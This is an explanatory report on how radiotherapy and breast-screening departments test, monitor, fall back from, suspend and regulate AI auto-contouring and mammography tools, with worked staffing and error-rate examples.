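A department may be right to exclude a structure from automatic outlining. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a RaySearch breast model on 21 patients in Houston. It outlined one patient's shoulder as the breast. The hospital had rejected the model's previous version, and the researchers advised against using the new one too. They also found that gel spacers, which doctors inject to push the rectum away from the prostate, made the software's outlines of both organs less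 accurate, probably because the training data did not include spacers.

The software's oesophagus outlines sometimes stopped short. In the dose calculations, the typical difference in mean dose between its outline and the clinical one was about 1% of the prescribed dose, but the average was 12% because a few patients had differences of up to 46%. A department that looked only at the typical patient would have approved the structure without seeing these large differences.

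Twenty random examinations would be too few to test whether the mammography tool detects cancer, because at six cancers per 1,000 women they would probably contain none. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes first testing a radiology tool on the institution's past examinations, then running a limited trial, deploying it fully, assessing its value, and continuing to monitor it. Within weeks, a service can measure how often the software flags women on each machine, but measuring how many cancers it misses takes thousands of examinations. Small services would have to pool results, for instance through Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry that helps practices monitor AI.

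### Checking every day

Once the auto-contouring tool is in use, the Royal College of Radiologists asks reviewers to start with the target volumes and the organs next to them, where errors matter most. It also asks them to view each structure on every slice in all three planes and to keep a list of the software's known errors to hand.

Reviewers should also use the right display window, the range of brightness shown on screen. Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a lung lesion that measured 4.7 cm³ when outlined in a soft-tissue window and 10.8 cm³ in a lung window. A reviewer using the wrong window might change a correct outline into a wrong one.

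A full check of ten organs that each span 40 slices in each of three planes takes 20 minutes at one second per view. In the OSAIRIS evaluation, the software saved 30 minutes on a head and neck case but only five on a prostate case, so a full check could use up most or all of the time saved. Checking the most important structures first is a sensible compromise, but editors do not know where the dose will fall until someone has made a plan. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach* describes a possible solution for organs in the brain, which is to use dose prediction to direct the review.

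The College also wants job plans to include protected time for review. This would remove one reason for only glancing at an outline, though nobody can ensure that staff use the time to look for errors. Departments can have reviewers rename each outline after checking it. This records that someone approved the outline, but not whether they scrolled through it.

A second program could outline the same organs and flag disagreements. Its usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises. In a hypothetical department that treats 1,000 patients a year and outlines ten organs for each, 2% of the 10,000 outlines contain an important error. If the second program flags 80% of those errors and 5% of the good outlines, staff get 650 flags, of which 160 are correct and 490, about three in four, are false. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 22 hours a year. If the department checked only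 the three organs nearest the target, staff would get 195 flags and be less tempted to dismiss them unread. Two programs trained on similar scans may also make the same mistake, which would then go unflagged.

Peer review by colleagues provides another check. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* cites a study in which peer review led to recommended changes in 38.5% of head and neck planning targets, including major ones in 22.5%. People had drawn those outlines, so the study doesn't show how much a second doctor would find after the same neat auto-contour has influenced both doctors.

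In mammography, a reader needs to know whether the software has analysed the examination. An image without marks could mean that the software found nothing, rejected the image or has not finished, and a reader who cannot tell which could be falsely reassured. The American College of Radiology wants readers to know when a tool has produced an output, and encourages manufacturers to show the tool's status and the reason for any rejection.

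### Working without the software

The Royal College of Radiologists says that a fully manual pathway should always be available. Software can break down, and a clinical trial may require outlines that it cannot draw. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in radiotherapy*, advice from the UK's professional body for medical physicists, Langmack and Lane (2024) add that a department could suddenly lose a cloud service if the service's manufacturer stopped trading. They also worry that reliance on AI could slow innovation, because skilled staff can start outlining a new organ almost at once, whereas a department that depends on AI may have to wait for a new model.

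The manual pathway works only if enough people can still use it. The College suggests that staff deliberately outline some cases by hand, but doesn't say how many. Mason and colleagues require new staff to learn manual contouring before they use the software.

Departments can combine this practice with monitoring. For example, each of eight editors could outline one recent patient from scratch every month, without seeing the auto-contour. The department would compare each new outline with the software's original and with the version the department approved, giving it 96 independent outlines a year to check against. An experienced colleague has to judge the important differences, because a difference doesn't always mean the software was wrong, especially if a beginner drew the new outline.

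Reading mammograms without software is easier to arrange, but a service may no longer have enough readers. If AI lets it drop second readings for 400 women a week and the AI is suddenly suspended, it must find people to do 400 extra readings a week. The service needs to agree cover in advance with its readers or a neighbouring service.

### Distinguishing AI drift from weaker checking

The College advises departments to rerun a test library at least once a year and after any change in the imaging system. Rerunning old scans can reveal only changes in the software or the computer that runs it, so the physicist has to add scans taken on a new scanner to test its effect.

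Barati's team did this after an upgrade in June 2025, rerunning between 18 and 21 commissioning scans for each of four body regions. The average results were mostly stable or slightly better, but in one of 18 chest patients the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. One failure in 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 27%, so the test was too small to establish how often such failures happen. The team left this patient out of its graph comparing the versions and reported the failure separately.

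Having experts draw outlines for every retest would take a lot of time. Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, compared successive versions of a Siemens product on 28 organs in 109 patients. They used oncologists' outlines only for organs where the versions differed significantly. This saves effort, but it could miss an error that every version makes, or a rare failure that hardly changes the average.

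No single measure detects both AI drift and weaker checking reliably.

| Measure | AI drift | Weaker checking |
|---|---|---|
| Test library with old scans | Detects changes in the software | Does not detect it |
| Recent scans outlined without seeing the AI | Detects changes in the software, scanner or patients, if common enough | Detects it if the approved outlines contain more errors |
| Flags per machine | Detects large shifts in mammography scores | Does not detect it |
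| Scanner and software records | Warn of a possible cause | Do not detect it |
| Editing by user | May rise or fall | May fall, but for good reasons too |
| Planted errors | Do not detect it | Detect a large fall in the catch rate |

Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend tracking both the software's accuracy and the time radiologists spend adjusting outlines. Like the number of edits, adjustment time can fall for good or bad reasons.

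A department can plant errors in copies of old cases, so that no wrong outline can reach a patient, and mix these copies with the normal workload. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. After each round, someone shows them what they missed. British screening readers already assess test sets in a national scheme called PERFORMS, and a similar set could include wrong AI outputs.

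The results are more reliable for a group than for one person. If a department divides 40 planted errors equally among eight editors, each gets five. An editor who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a 26% chance of missing two or more of those five. A manager who treated that result as proof of carelessness would often be wrong, and staff who feared punishment might start editing everything.

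Frequent false alarms could undermine monitoring too. If a service counts flags weekly on five machines, with limits that normal variation crosses 5% of the time, it will investigate about 13 false alarms a year. Requiring two unusual weeks in a row reduces that to less than one a year but delays detection by a week. A threefold rise should still trigger action immediately.

### When to restrict, suspend and restore a tool

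The American College of Radiology asks governance groups to define in advance when they will return a tool to an earlier version or retire it. It says physicists can help set these criteria. The rules below are examples, not published standards.

| Action | Auto-contouring tool | Mammography tool |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | An organ outline fails badly in one kind of patient, so the department removes that organ or those patients from the scope of use | One machine's flag rate stays outside its limits for two weeks, so the service stops using AI on that machine |
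| Suspend | An outline error reaches an approved plan and would break a dose limit, or the manufacturer changes the software without notice | The flag rate jumps on every machine, or the software skips examinations without telling readers |
| Restore | Staff know the cause, and the tool passes tests on new local cases like those that failed | Staff know the cause, and the software performs as expected for several weeks with its output hidden from readers |

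One named person should be able to suspend a tool immediately, without a meeting. The decision to restore it can take longer and should involve the governance group. Restarting the tool after a few good days could be a mistake, because a fault that affects 2% of patients may not appear again for weeks.

If reviewers start catching fewer of the planted errors, the department needs a different response. Suspending the software would protect patients but wouldn't explain why reviewers had missed errors. The department could first limit the tool to organs where staff still catch nearly all planted errors, then change the screen layout, give reviewers more time and repeat the test. If the rate of serious missed errors stayed high, the department would have to suspend the tool even though the software had not changed.

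A department that suspends the software must also decide which earlier patients to check. If the physicist discovers in October that a June upgrade shortened oesophagus outlines, the department must find everyone it has planned since the upgrade and check those still on treatment first. It can do this only if it has kept the original auto-contours and their software versions. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that planning systems may drop the version information when they create a new file, and advises archiving the software's original output.

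A department may be unable to go back to an older version of a cloud product that the manufacturer updates centrally. The department should therefore ask about this before buying the product, and ask for notice of every update.

### Binding duties and professional advice

The law requires some of this work, but most of the detailed methods come from professional advice.

| Rule | Who must act | What it requires |
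|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using the system | Competent people to oversee it, monitoring, and suspension if it presents a risk |
| Directive 2013/59/Euratom | EU member states, through national law | A study of accidental exposure risks in radiotherapy, equipment testing, and a medical physics expert |
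| Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 | Employers and staff in Great Britain | Quality assurance, a radiotherapy risk study, expert physics advice and clear individual responsibilities |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturers and health organisations, respectively, in England | Digital clinical risk management, including a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer |
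| US medical device law | Manufacturers and hospitals | Reports of certain deaths and serious injuries, and for manufacturers also some malfunctions |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices don't apply yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. It postponed the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the Act will apply on top of the existing device rules, although it may not treat purely ancillary AI features as high-risk.

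Some products may stay outside these duties for longer. Article 111(2) of the Act largely exempts systems on the market before the deadline until their design changes significantly, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments clarified which systems qualify. The original Act also set a 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities, which may matter to public hospitals. A tool that a department bought in 2027 may therefore not meet Article 14 a year later.

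Article 14 explicitly names automation bias, which is unusual in law, but it requires only that the system enable people to remain aware of the bias. A manufacturer could therefore comply with this wording by providing training and an on-screen notice, without measuring how many errors users catch. In the earlier experiments, the students and radiologists who received warnings still followed wrong outputs.

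The Euratom Directive dates from 2013 and does not mention AI. It requires a risk study in radiotherapy but does not name a method, and FMEA fits the requirement well. Medical physics experts must be closely involved in radiotherapy, while for most lower-dose imaging, including mammography, they are involved as appropriate, for consultation and advice. The Directive covers only ionising radiation, so it does not apply to software that detects aneurysms on MRI.

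In Britain, Langmack and Lane stress that radiotherapy law requires individual accountability. The Royal College of Radiologists says that AI does not change the roles in the 2017 regulations, and Mackay and colleagues give the professional who approves an auto-contour overall responsibility for its use. Clear accountability does not make plausible errors easier to see. The employer has to provide the training and time that make the responsibility reasonable.

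American regulators have so far concentrated on manufacturers. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make changes that the FDA has approved in advance, without a new application for each one. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency also recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after sale. Federal device law has no general requirement that hospitals rerun a test library or measure automation bias. Mammography facilities must, however, follow up positive mammograms and have a physicist survey their equipment every year, which gives them some of the data they would need for such checks.

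The college guidance, the Langmack and Lane advice and the joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline are not laws. The American College of Radiology states that its document does not set a legal standard of care and cautions against using it in litigation, but it also cites an Arizona judge's opinion that professional guidelines can help a court decide what standard applies. Advice may also gain force through quality designations and accreditation. AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* reports that facilities that follow the document can earn a quality designation, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, an article on quality management, mentions a formal accreditation programme that the College's council may approve in spring 2027.

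### Evidence and staff time

The grades below reflect how directly researchers have tested each control. "Good" means the control has exposed real faults in more than one setting, "some" means there are a few small or single-centre results, and "weak" means the support for it comes mainly from reasoning or expert advice.

| Control | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on local patients and machines | Exposed unsuitable mammography thresholds in Scotland and London, and an unsuitable breast model in Houston | Good |
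| Counting flags per machine | Revealed large shifts in Scotland and London, but would barely register missed cancers | Good for large shifts |
| Rerunning a test library | Found a gross spinal canal failure after an upgrade | Some |
| Planted-error tests | Showed that staff missed errors an FMEA team expected them to catch | Some, as a measurement |
| Clearer screen layout | Five new residents found every planted error after a redesign | Some, in a tiny group |
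| Editing records with feedback | Changed one radiographer's behaviour, with unknown effects on accuracy | Weak |
| Dose-based review and protected time | Follow from how dose errors arise and from the effects of time pressure | Weak |
| Second contouring program | Risk analyses estimated the benefit of similar checks instead of measuring it | Weak |
| Scheduled manual practice | No direct measurement of skill loss in contouring | Weak |
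| Written suspension rules | Professional advice | Weak |

Weak evidence is not a good reason to drop a control that takes little time or money. A department needs a way to work during a software failure, even if no trial has tested fallback plans. It is reasonable to ask for a local test before adopting a control that takes a lot of time or money, such as a second program that flags hundreds of outlines.

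Controls use up part of the time that AI saves. In a hypothetical department with 1,500 patients a year, the software saves 15 minutes per patient, or 375 hours. Manual practice takes 96 hours, 80 planted errors take 27 hours, and the test library, reports and meetings take another 76, which leaves a saving of 176 hours a year. In the first year, commissioning ten protocols takes a further 100 hours if two clinicians each spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 cases.

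AI may save less time than expected. *Contouring in transition*, a survey of radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, found that only 40% of those who used AI to outline target volumes reported real savings in time. Langmack and Lane advise hospitals not to expect dramatic short-term gains in efficiency or to use AI as a reason to cut staff. A hospital that uses all 375 hours for extra patients will have nobody free to run the tests, and may not learn that its software has changed or that its staff have stopped catching the software's errors.
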